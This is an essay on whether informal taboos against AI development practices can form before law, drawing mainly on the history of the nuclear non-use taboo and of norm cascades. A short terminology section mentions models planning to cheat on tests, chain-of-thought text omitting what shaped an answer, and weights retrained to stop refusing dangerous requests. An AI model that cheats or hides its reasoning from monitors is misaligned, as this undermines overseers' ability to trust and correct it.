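# Can informal taboos against specific AI development practices form before law does?

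## What a taboo is and how to recognise one

A taboo is a prohibition that people keep because the act itself feels wrong to them, whether or not the law forbids it. Many taboos are ancient and concern food, sex or the dead, but some recent ones concern technology. Governments have held back from certain weapons, and scientists from certain experiments, when no binding rule stopped them. Some researchers and campaigners hope that a few ways of building and releasing artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become unacceptable in the same way before legislatures act. How realistic that hope is depends on how taboos form and whether they restrain people who want to do what is prohibited.

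New York subway riders have an unwritten rule against asking strangers for their seats, though no law forbids it. In the spring of 1972, the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent ten students onto crowded trains to break it. According to Luo (2004), in *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?*, the students asked 41 riders without giving a reason, and 68 percent of the time people stood up or slid over. Yet the students found it hard to ask. One was afraid she would throw up, and an earlier volunteer who had promised twenty attempts managed only fourteen. Milgram thought his students were making a fuss until he tried it himself and could not get the words out. When he finally got a seat, he felt "as if I were going to perish". A few riders did object, including one who lectured the asker on manners, but most of the punishment was the discomfort the askers felt before any rider responded.

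### Norms, taboos and their neighbours

A norm is a shared standard of what a given kind of actor ought or ought not to do. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) use nearly the same definition in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* and identify "oughtness" as the quality that separates norms from other rules. Doctors, soldiers and subway riders each have different norms, so one can always ask whose norm it is.

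A taboo is a strong norm that prohibits an act. People feel the act is wrong in itself, and anyone who even proposes it loses standing. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, Tannenwald (1999) defines the taboo as the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Fifty years in which nobody does something may therefore be the result of a taboo, but they are not the taboo. Finnemore and Sikkink also separate norms from behaviour, because a researcher who defines a norm by what people do can no longer ask whether the norm changed what they do.

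Other things produce the same outward restraint. Take a company that could sell some product and doesn't.

- It may be acting from habit. The company has always done something else, and nobody would mind if it switched.
- It may be acting from self-interest. It expects poor sales, a lawsuit or retaliation by a rival, and it would start selling tomorrow if the sums came out differently.
- It may have made a voluntary pledge, a public promise that it can withdraw without breaking any law, though perhaps at some cost to its name.
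- It may be obeying binding law, which a court or regulator can enforce against it.

These overlap a good deal in practice. A pledge can express a sincere norm or be a way to delay regulation, and its text will usually read the same in both cases.

"Before law" means while no binding rule forbids the actor in question from doing the act. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the same act in the same year can be unlawful for one government and merely frowned upon for its neighbour. Voluntary pledges do not count as law, even if formally signed. Some cases are hard to classify. When Tannenwald wrote, lawyers still disagreed about whether the use of nuclear weapons was legal.

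### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life cycle of a norm in three stages. It starts with norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who campaign for a new norm. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped to found what became the Red Cross. Commanders then regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant's circle had to persuade them that medics were neutral. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to speak from, and they spend much of their effort on what to call the issue. For example, opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision".

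If the persuasion succeeds with enough actors, the norm reaches a tipping point and then spreads by a different process, in a stage Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. Governments adopt the norm without pressure from a movement at home, because they want other governments to regard them as legitimate, they want to fit in, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Votes for women are Finnemore and Sikkink's best-measured example. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, but some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on landmines spread faster. About sixty states supported it by May 1997, and by December, on Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 had joined the treaty. In both cases the tipping point came when roughly a third of the world's states had accepted the norm, and they suggest that it rarely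 comes sooner.

It also matters who those actors are. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state's support. A landmine ban supported only by countries without landmines would have achieved very little, so it mattered that France and Britain, both producers, came to support the ban in mid-1997. The norm cascaded even though the United States refused to join.

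In the last stage, people stop discussing the matter. Few now debate whether women should vote. Much of this change comes from professional training, which teaches newcomers what their colleagues value as well as how to do the job. Finnemore and Sikkink give an example from their own field. The journal that published their article had run only one piece on gender or women in its first fifty years. They suspect a norm was responsible, and point out that this could have happened without editors rejecting anything, because authors may not have thought to submit such work.

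The model describes norms that succeeded much better than it predicts which ones will. Many norms never reach a critical mass of support. Temperance didn't, even though the movement shared many of its organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when they will. They do report hypotheses that norms spread more easily when they are clear and specific, and when they forbid bodily harm to innocent people, particularly if the chain from cause to injury is short. Richard Price, a historian of the ban on chemical weapons, disputes that a norm's content decides whether it succeeds, because he considers those weapons no more terrible than others that were never prohibited. If the hypotheses are right, they are discouraging for AI taboos, because the feared harms mostly lie in the future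 and the path from a training decision to an injured person is long and contested.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that, in most cases, a norm must become part of specific international rules and organisations before it can reach the tipping point. Written rules settle what counts as a violation and who should respond to one. On this account, law often comes after a norm has emerged but before it reaches the tipping point. Law isn't strictly necessary, since women's suffrage cascaded without international rules, but a norm without it needs another way to settle those questions.

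Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third is of little use for AI because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. They wrote about states, of which there are nearly two hundred, whereas a third of these companies is one or two firms, and nearly every firm is critical. Campaigners can still target companies. The 1998 article mentions activists who lobbied McDonald's over its sandwich packaging, and Sikkink (2024), in *How International Relations Theory on Norm Cascades Can Inform the Politics of Climate Change*, judges that the most promising climate campaigns target fossil fuel companies and the government policies that support them.

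### What a norm does

Tannenwald separates three effects that a norm can have. The obvious one, which Tannenwald calls *regulative*, is to restrain someone who would otherwise have acted.

A norm can also change the categories people use and how they see themselves, which Tannenwald calls a *constitutive* effect. The norm against nuclear use helped to create the category "weapons of mass destruction" and the idea that a civilised state does not use them. A leader who has absorbed that idea no longer treats nuclear use as an option to weigh against others, and an adviser who proposes it has to justify raising it.

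The remaining effect is *permissive*, and campaigners rarely intend it. When a norm focuses attention on one forbidden act, similar acts look acceptable by contrast. Tannenwald argues that the stigma on nuclear weapons shielded very destructive conventional weapons from the scrutiny they deserved. In AI, if people came to firmly oppose publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download, selling access to it might start to look like the responsible choice, whatever its own risks.

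### Why an act not done proves little

Most things that nobody does are not taboo. They may be pointless or expensive, or the other side may be able to retaliate. Tannenwald remarks that the causes of "nonevents" are notoriously hard to pin down. Realists hold that states act on power and interest and that their norms follow from these, so they will explain a long record of restraint by saying that restraint happened to serve the states' interests.

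To tell a taboo from self-interest, Tannenwald looks at how officials argued about the decision. If interest alone restrained them, they should have talked about usefulness, cost, supply and retaliation, whereas under a taboo some of them should have said that the act was simply wrong, or that "we just don't do things like this". Realists can reply that moral talk is weak evidence, and often it is. The evidence is stronger when it comes from people who wanted to do the thing. An official who complains that squeamish colleagues have ruled out a useful option has no motive to invent the squeamishness, and Tannenwald found such officials in the American record.

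Restraint can come from self-interest and a norm at the same time. A government that holds back only because it fears an outcry is acting out of prudence, but the outcry would come from people who think the act is wrong. Tannenwald says that in such a case the norm operates *instrumentally*, as a constraint imposed from outside, and that it operates *substantively* when the decision-makers hold it themselves. Both are effects of a norm, but restraint based on fear of an outcry lasts about as long as the actor expects to be seen.

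Silence about a practice is also hard to interpret. People may not discuss it because they have fully absorbed a norm against it, or because it interests nobody. Their reaction when somebody does raise it shows which explanation is right.

Experiments can separate some of these factors. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, a 2026 article by the political scientists Lauren Sukin, David Allison and Stephen Herzog for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes one in which more than a thousand Americans chose between hypothetical military strikes. The type of weapon, the chance of success and the destruction varied independently. Expected civilian deaths affected opinion most, but respondents also disliked nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as such, even when the alternatives were equally effective and killed as many people. The academic paper on the same survey, *Too brutal for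 war*, describes this as reliance on "categorical heuristics", meaning that people judged the kind of weapon as well as the result. This is close to what we should expect if people see using these weapons as "wrong in itself". But the survey asked the public about imaginary wars, and respondents didn't have to give anything up, so evidence about actual decisions has to come from history.

### Four questions

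Four questions help to tell a taboo from the things that resemble it:

1. Did the actor decline something usable and advantageous?
2. Did the people deciding give reasons of right and wrong?
3. When a breach occurred (an act that the norm forbids, whether deliberate or accidental), did anyone deny it, excuse it or punish it?
4. Did the restraint last when it became costly?

The question about breaches is useful because a breach is often the best evidence that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States explaining at length why it had to keep landmines in South Korea. Without a norm against landmines, it would have had nothing to explain. A breach that passes without comment is a much worse sign for the norm.

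A face-search app, which would let anyone photograph a stranger and learn who they are, is a reasonable test case. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book on the subject, says in the Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) that technology companies "had all agreed" nobody should build such an app, and that no federal privacy law in the United States addressed it.

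The companies were certainly withholding something usable. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google and Facebook had each developed a tool of this kind internally and held it back, and it calls the industry's attitude a "taboo". Their reasons are less clear. In KUNC's *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (2023), Hill recalls Eric Schmidt of Google saying in 2011 that this was the one technology the company had developed and then decided to withhold, because it was too dangerous. But ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* says Schmidt presented the decision as a response to widespread criticism of how Google had handled privacy in earlier launches. Both accounts can be true, but ITPro's describes the instrumental kind of restraint, by a company that had just been criticised.

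Then a start-up, Clearview AI, built the tool, and police forces used it in criminal investigations. Any agreement among the large companies did not restrain a newcomer with less to lose.

Large companies still seem to find face recognition embarrassing. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found unactivated face-recognition code, known inside Meta as NameTag, in the companion app for Meta's smart glasses, which was on more than 50 million phones. Meta had said that the feature "does not exist", according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The company removed the code within a day of the story, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). A firm that knows others think the act wrong would behave like this, but so would a firm worried about lawsuits. Somebody at Meta had also thought the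 feature worth preparing once the company had camera glasses to sell, which suggests that the restraint was weakening as the feature became commercially useful. Taken together, the answers suggest that big companies observed a norm largely to protect their reputations, and that this norm fell short of a taboo.

### The idea in AI, and some terms

In *A case for AI taboos*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider argues that societies with talking, reasoning machines will need taboos. On this view, taboos protect people from temptations they cannot reliably resist alone, so they forbid more than preventing the harm strictly requires. Schneider's model is the religious ban on images, which forbids statues whether or not anyone worships them. Without full confidence in any of them, Schneider proposes taboos against passing on a chatbot's raw output as a reply to someone, giving bots humanlike names,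 and requiring workers or students to automate themselves. Schneider also insists that a taboo has to "exact a cost" from those who break it.

Most of Schneider's candidate taboos concern how ordinary people and employers use AI. Other proposals concern developers (the companies and other bodies that train AI models), especially frontier developers, who train the most capable models. Three technical terms come up often in debates about these proposals.

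*Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, many billions of them in a large system. They make up the model, so anyone with a copy can run it or train it further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot recall it, because the copies are on other people's machines. Users of a closed model send requests to computers the developer controls, so the developer can change or withdraw the model later.

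A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. People or other models can check this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The text is useful but imperfect evidence, because a model can leave out something that shaped its answer.

These practices also differ in how easily an outsider can spot a breach. Anyone with an internet connection can see that a developer has published a model's weights, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer to tell them whether it graded the chain of thought during training.

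## Nuclear weapons since 1945

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The countries that own these weapons have never accepted a treaty banning their use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members from acquiring them, but it allows five (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to keep theirs until they disarm, and none has. In 1996 the World Court advised that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, though it could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and *Where has all the disarmament gone?* (Wittner, 2026) puts the total at about 12,100 warheads.

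### Four American wars

Tannenwald compares four wars in which American leaders could use nuclear weapons without fearing nuclear retaliation: the war against Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She chose these wars because fear of retaliation would otherwise be enough to explain the restraint. For each war, she asks whether supporters or opponents of using the bomb had to justify their position.

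In 1945, few Americans objected to using the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons" of the time. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo in one night that March, killing 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died at once in Hiroshima. Most officials who knew about the bomb assumed that the military would drop it when it was ready, so there was hardly a decision to make. About 86 percent of Americans polled soon after the war approved of the atomic bombings. President Truman was less comfortable with them than the public. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005), a study of the taboo's origins, reports that he ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible to think about.

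Five years later the argument had changed. China's entry into the Korean War in November 1950 threatened the American-led forces with defeat, and Truman's advisers discussed using atomic weapons on and off for a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, raised military objections. The stockpile was small and might be needed in Europe, Korea had few good targets, and using the bomb without settling the war would weaken it as a deterrent. Other officials worried about the damage to America's reputation. One State Department officer warned that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so using it would hurt the United States even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombing. When Truman let slip to reporters that the weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Some officials also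 had moral objections, though several of these are known from memoirs and interviews, in which people tend to overstate their past scruples. Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, later said that destroying Chinese cities would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain".

The prohibition was still loose. Truman's administration secretly sent nuclear weapons components to the western Pacific, according to *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, the Arms Control Association's review of Tannenwald's work, and in April 1951 the commander in Korea received authority to answer a major Chinese air attack with an atomic strike.

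The best evidence from Korea comes from Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, who wanted to use the bomb. By 1953 the stockpile had grown from 250 weapons to 1,187, and Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring. Eisenhower argued that they were cheaper than conventional explosives and suggested a target. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". Dulles conceded that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". Both men thought the constraint foolish, and they complained about it in secret meetings with their own advisers, so they were not posturing for Moscow or voters.

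But the constraint might not have held. In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks collapsed. A few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms for their own reasons. Tannenwald concludes that the emerging taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and gained time, and that China's decision then removed the reason to use it.

Vietnam is a harder test because the United States lost. Robert McNamara, defense secretary to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, said in a 1964 discussion that he couldn't imagine a case for nuclear weapons there. By his own account, he had advised both presidents never to use them first, and they had agreed, although official policy in Europe rested on the threat of first use. By this time it was risky for an official even to study the option. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, recalled that anyone in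 the Pentagon caught thinking seriously about it would "find his neck in the wringer in short order". In 1965 Cohen described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners, including one whose nuclear explosion would have only conventional effects on the target. They opposed every version, even one that would explode inside the United States. During the siege of Khe Sanh in early 1968, the American commander in Vietnam set up a secret group to study nuclear options, but Washington shut it down for fear of a leak. Rumours got out anyway, and the White House denied them.

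Richard Nixon had no moral qualms about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, drew up a plan called Duck Hook for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on the mountain passes that carried its supplies. Nixon cancelled the whole plan after huge antiwar protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have refrained if he could have used nuclear weapons secretly, as he had bombed Cambodia. The taboo restrained him because other people, including members of his own government, believed in it.

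By the Gulf War of 1991, senior officials themselves defended the prohibition on using nuclear weapons. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and no nuclear weapons, and the open desert suited small nuclear strikes on troops. Yet President Bush decided in December 1990 that the United States would not answer even a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. When the defense secretary asked about nuclear options, Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." Still, the administration was happy to let Saddam Hussein worry. It had nearly a thousand nuclear weapons aboard ships in the Gulf and made veiled threats that it did not intend to carry out.

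Tannenwald's clearest example of a taboo making other violence look acceptable comes from the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, which officials compared to small nuclear blasts, and wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems. Large numbers of civilians later died of disease and lack of food and medical care. Officials stressed that conventional weapons could do as much damage as nuclear weapons without raising the same moral problems.

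### Where the norm came from

The taboo against using nuclear weapons formed despite years of opposition from the United States, the most powerful state, though powerful states often shape international rules to suit themselves. After Hiroshima, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, led an effort to play down reports of radiation sickness, apparently because officials feared that people would class the bomb with poison gas. Eisenhower's government wanted small nuclear weapons to be treated as ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as other countries could get them. American diplomats repeatedly voted against United Nations resolutions that called nuclear use illegal.

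Tannenwald describes several ways the norm developed anyway, including through a popular movement. In October 1949, citizens of Hiroshima defied the occupation authorities and held the first rally openly demanding abolition of the bomb. The Stockholm appeal of 1950, a petition for a ban, collected 500 million signatures worldwide. The movement grew during the 1950s as fallout from bomb tests became a public concern.

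The Cold War helped the stigma on nuclear weapons grow, though for cynical reasons. A communist-led body had launched the Stockholm appeal, and the Soviet Union kept proposing a ban on use while it built bombs, since a stigma would have hurt the West, which relied on them more. Western governments saw this as propaganda and rejected a ban without verified disarmament, but they had to appear interested in peace. Both superpowers therefore joined disarmament talks that neither took very seriously, and the talks kept the weapons' special status in the news.

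States without nuclear weapons had the most to gain from a norm, because they had nothing else to protect them from a nuclear attack. They used the United Nations, whose General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons in its first resolution, in January 1946. Assembly votes did not bind the nuclear powers, but because of them those governments had to explain themselves year after year.

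American officials also helped create the taboo, partly by accident. Truman refused to let the military keep the bombs and gave them to a civilian agency, telling colleagues that the weapon killed "women and children and unarmed people" and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science organiser in the war, drafted a 1945 communiqué that referred to weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", though he later explained that he had mainly meant biological weapons. In 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a category and listed atomic weapons first. Dulles spent the following decade arguing that atomic weapons did not belong in it.

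Repetition also strengthened the taboo. Each crisis that passed without nuclear use made any later use look like a bigger step, whatever the reasons for restraint had been. According to Tannenwald, the norm emerged in the 1950s and consolidated in the years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. So the taboo took at least fifteen years to settle, and the leading nuclear power opposed it for most of that time.

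### Rival explanations

The most popular alternative explanation is deterrence, which holds that nuclear states held back because they feared retaliation. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, grants that a taboo almost certainly exists but doubts that it would prevent nuclear use on its own. It attributes the Cold War's outcome to each superpower's efforts to convince the other that it would never gain from a strike. This is hard to dispute for a war between the superpowers after the late 1950s, and Tannenwald doesn't dispute it. But deterrence doesn't explain restraint well in wars against opponents who could not retaliate. Argentina could not have retaliated against Britain in 1982, nor could the Afghan resistance against the Soviet Union. Vietnam had nuclear-armed friends, but McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear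 of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply played very little part in American restraint. Officials did fear that China would send troops, as it had in Korea, and this fear of a bigger war partly explains why they held back.

Non-nuclear states also seem to have expected restraint. Paul's *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation* (1995) lists five wars or offensives they began against nuclear-armed opponents: China's intervention in Korea, North Vietnam's offensives, Egypt and Syria's 1973 attack on Israel, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands and Iraq's 1991 attacks on Israel. If those governments believed a nuclear reply was likely, they took extraordinary risks. Their confidence could have come from belief in the taboo or from a judgement that the stakes were too small to provoke a nuclear reply, and the list alone doesn't show which.

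Another possible explanation is that the weapons weren't much use, and the evidence for this is stronger than Tannenwald allows. On Vietnam, she relies on Bundy's view that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, possibly with fewer deaths than the actual war caused. But in a secret 1967 study for the Pentagon, Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and two other scientists concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage there and would do it serious harm if the enemy obtained some and responded with them. Powell describes a similar finding in his memoirs. In the months before the Gulf War, a staff study he ordered showed that seriously damaging a single Iraqi armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Given that finding, his remark "let's not even think about nukes" sounds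 less like pure revulsion.

Tannenwald replies that judgements of usefulness depended partly on the norm. In Korea, officers who favoured the bomb found plenty of targets and those who opposed it found hardly any. American troops had no training in nuclear warfare in 1950, partly because Truman had shown little enthusiasm for preparing them. Later governments bought better conventional weapons because they did not want to depend on nuclear ones, and by 1991 they no longer needed nuclear weapons. This reply is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because any practical reason for restraint can be attributed to the taboo. The best evidence against the skeptic comes from cases where officials thought the weapon useful and still felt blocked: Eisenhower and Dulles in 1953, and the frustrated enthusiasts like Cohen.

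T. V. Paul, a political scientist, accepts that something beyond deterrence restrained the nuclear powers but thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. His 2009 book, *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that leaders followed a tradition, which rests largely on reputation. A leader who used the bomb against a weak opponent would look monstrous and set a precedent for others. Governments that keep plans for first use and issue nuclear threats are hardly treating the act as unthinkable. Paul's account fits Eisenhower and Nixon very well but fits McNamara less well. In 1997 McNamara insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the restraint and that "we thought it was wrong". Tannenwald herself finds it implausible that world opinion played no part.

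Paul calls the non-use of nuclear weapons a tradition and Tannenwald calls it a taboo, but they disagree less than the two terms imply. The leaders Paul describes are responding to a taboo that other people hold, which is what Tannenwald means by a norm operating instrumentally.

The economist Thomas Schelling offered a more abstract explanation. Two enemies who want to limit a war but can't negotiate while fighting it need a line that both can recognise without discussion, which Schelling called a *focal point*. "No nuclear weapons" is a focal point, but "only small nuclear weapons" isn't, because there is no natural place to stop once the first has gone off. This explains why Cohen's audience did not care how little damage the explosion would do, since a line that depended on the size of the blast would invite argument about every weapon near it.

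A focal point explains less when only one side has the weapons, because there is no mutual limit to protect. Tannenwald finds little sign in the records of the early 1950s that American leaders worried about showing the weapons to be usable, as they might have if they had been guarding the line between nuclear and conventional weapons for a later war with the Soviet Union. She also objects that this line had to be created. In 1945 hardly anyone in government saw a moral boundary between atomic bombing and firebombing, and it took a decade of politics to draw one. Schelling's idea and hers seem to work together here, since campaigners and diplomats made the line matter and its clarity made it easy to keep.

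### Would the public object?

If the taboo rests on public revulsion, surveys should detect it. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They gave a representative sample of voting-age Americans a mock news story about a terrorist group with a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, and asked whether the United States should destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles. They varied each strike's chance of success. When both had a 90 percent chance, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional chance fell to 45 percent, about 51 percent did. Most people therefore preferred conventional weapons when both strikes were equally likely to succeed, but many were willing to use nuclear weapons for a military advantage. Those who still opposed the nuclear strike often said they feared setting a precedent.

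*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by Sagan and Valentino, reports a 2015 survey of Americans that used a scenario modelled on Truman's choice. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, and the ground war that follows stalls. Respondents chose between fighting on, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent when it would kill two million. In both versions, nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president had already ordered the strike.

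Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). They found substantial support in all four countries for using nuclear weapons when doing so would give a military advantage. The British were the most reluctant.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery responded to the Iran study in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They repeated and extended the experiment and argued that its design had hidden people's moral views. Most Americans agree, when asked, that deliberately attacking civilians is wrong, and support for bombing the city fell when the questions reminded respondents of law and ethics. The original scenario gave respondents two options and no one to discuss them with. A real president would hear from lawyers, generals and allied governments, some of whom would certainly bring up the law, but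 would also hear about dying soldiers, which could increase support for the bombing. In the experiment on weapon types by Sukin and colleagues, respondents disliked nuclear weapons even when the alternatives did the same harm, so an aversion seems to exist, though it isn't strong enough to count as a refusal.

These surveys show that a president who used the bomb could probably find public support at home, at least at first. They are much weaker evidence about whether a president would want to use it. Leaders spend years in institutions with their own norms about what is acceptable, and they answer to foreign governments as well as voters. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined records of 26 war games that American officials and strategists played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who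 had none. Leaders also do not respond to average opinion. The enormous crowds that made Nixon cancel Duck Hook in 1969 did not need to be a majority of the country.

### Strain since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a country without nuclear weapons, put the norm under open pressure. On the first day, in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned outsiders that interfering would bring consequences they had never seen, and three days later he raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces. That September, with his army in retreat, he threatened to use every means available to defend Russian territory and said he was not bluffing. He then said that the United States had set a precedent by using nuclear weapons against Japan. In 2024 Russia published a new doctrine with looser conditions for nuclear use. It has also placed nuclear weapons in Belarus. In *Nuclear weapons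 – the elephant in the room in Ukraine peace talks*, Eblenkamp (2026) calls for removing those weapons along with the American ones in six European countries.

Other governments objected to Russia's threats. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, China and India, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia has not used one, even when it was losing ground. The taboo may be part of the reason, but American officials had also privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and a nuclear strike on a long and scattered front might have gained little. Minutes of Eisenhower's meetings made it possible to tell these motives apart in his case, but nobody outside the Kremlin can read Russia's. The threats did Russia fairly little harm, and they probably made Western governments slower to send Ukraine some weapons.

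In 2026 the strain on the taboo came from Washington. On 7 April, during the American war with Iran, President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization". Von Hippel and Mousavian (2026), in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, took this as a barely veiled threat of a massive nuclear attack on cities. By 1 September, Nicastro (2026) was reporting in *Iran War Day 186* that Trump had ruled out nuclear use. The reasons he has given are practical. Asked about it once, he said that Iran was already "totally defeated militarily" and called the question stupid, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*. In October he said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to," as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026). These reasons leave open what he would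 do if he thought the weapons were needed, whereas Sununu's "we just don't do things like that" applied regardless of need.

Policy is moving towards more nuclear options. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, is leading a review of nuclear strategy, and the analyst Joe Cirincione warns in Firstpost's *'Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces'* (2026) that the review could lower the threshold for nuclear war. In testimony published in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026), Colby describes the purpose as "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency". Taken at face value, that means answering someone else's nuclear weapons, which the taboo on first use has never forbidden. But Eisenhower's advisers wanted small nuclear weapons for a purpose other than this, and a future president could too once they are available.

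### What the ban treaty has added

In 2017 a group of non-nuclear states wrote the prohibition into a treaty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has 75 members and another 26 signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to UN News's *'Nuclear weapons do not make us safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states, which are the "critical" states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, has joined. The landmine ban, by contrast, won over critical states such as France and Britain.

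Nearly all members of the nuclear ban treaty had renounced nuclear weapons before they signed it. The treaty turns their political position into a legal duty, extends it to threats to use the weapons, and gives them a regular forum to argue that deterrence is illegitimate. Their first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. The conference also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

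The treaty has so far shown little sign of changing what the nuclear powers do. Wittner puts world spending on nuclear weapons at $119 billion in 2025, up 19 percent in a year, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. But the General Assembly resolutions of the 1950s looked just as futile to the officials who voted against them.

### Is it a taboo?

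Some of the governments that declined to use nuclear weapons in Korea, Eisenhower's above all, thought the weapons were usable and would give them an advantage. In Vietnam the advantage is doubtful, and in the Gulf it was small.

People gave moral reasons against using nuclear weapons from Truman's presidency onwards, and by the 1960s some of the most senior officials in Washington personally believed in the prohibition. Eisenhower and Nixon did not, and were restrained mainly by people who did. The American record supports calling the prohibition a taboo from about the 1960s to at least 1991, although individual presidents did not always share it. The evidence is too thin to say whether a similar taboo existed in Russia, China, Israel, India, Pakistan or North Korea.

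Nobody knows how the world would react to a breach, because there hasn't been one since the norm formed. Reactions to lesser offences give a hint. Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington after Truman's slip about using the bomb in 1950. Officials furiously denied the Khe Sanh rumours, and Putin's threats drew a rebuke that Russia's own diplomats had to accept. These cases don't show whether other countries would punish a government that used one small nuclear weapon and won.

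The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, so the restraint held even when a nuclear power was losing a war. But no nuclear power has yet had to maintain it while facing conquest. Even Rusk, who found the weapons abhorrent, thought a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe might be an exception.

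## Poison gas, submarines and the bombing of cities

Governments have broken the norm against poison gas many times, unlike the norm against nuclear weapons, but it has survived each time. The Second World War is the best case to study because the governments that kept gas off the battlefields of Europe had also accepted limits on submarine attacks and on bombing civilians, and they abandoned both limits within about a year of the war's start.

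### A ban that came before the weapon

In 1899 delegates from 26 governments met at The Hague to discuss limits on war. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, most of them promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such a projectile at the time. The promise applied only in wars between governments that had made it, and it lapsed if any other government joined the fighting. Admiral Alfred Mahan, representing the United States, refused to make the promise, arguing that nobody could prove a weapon cruel before it existed. Britain did not join until 1907.

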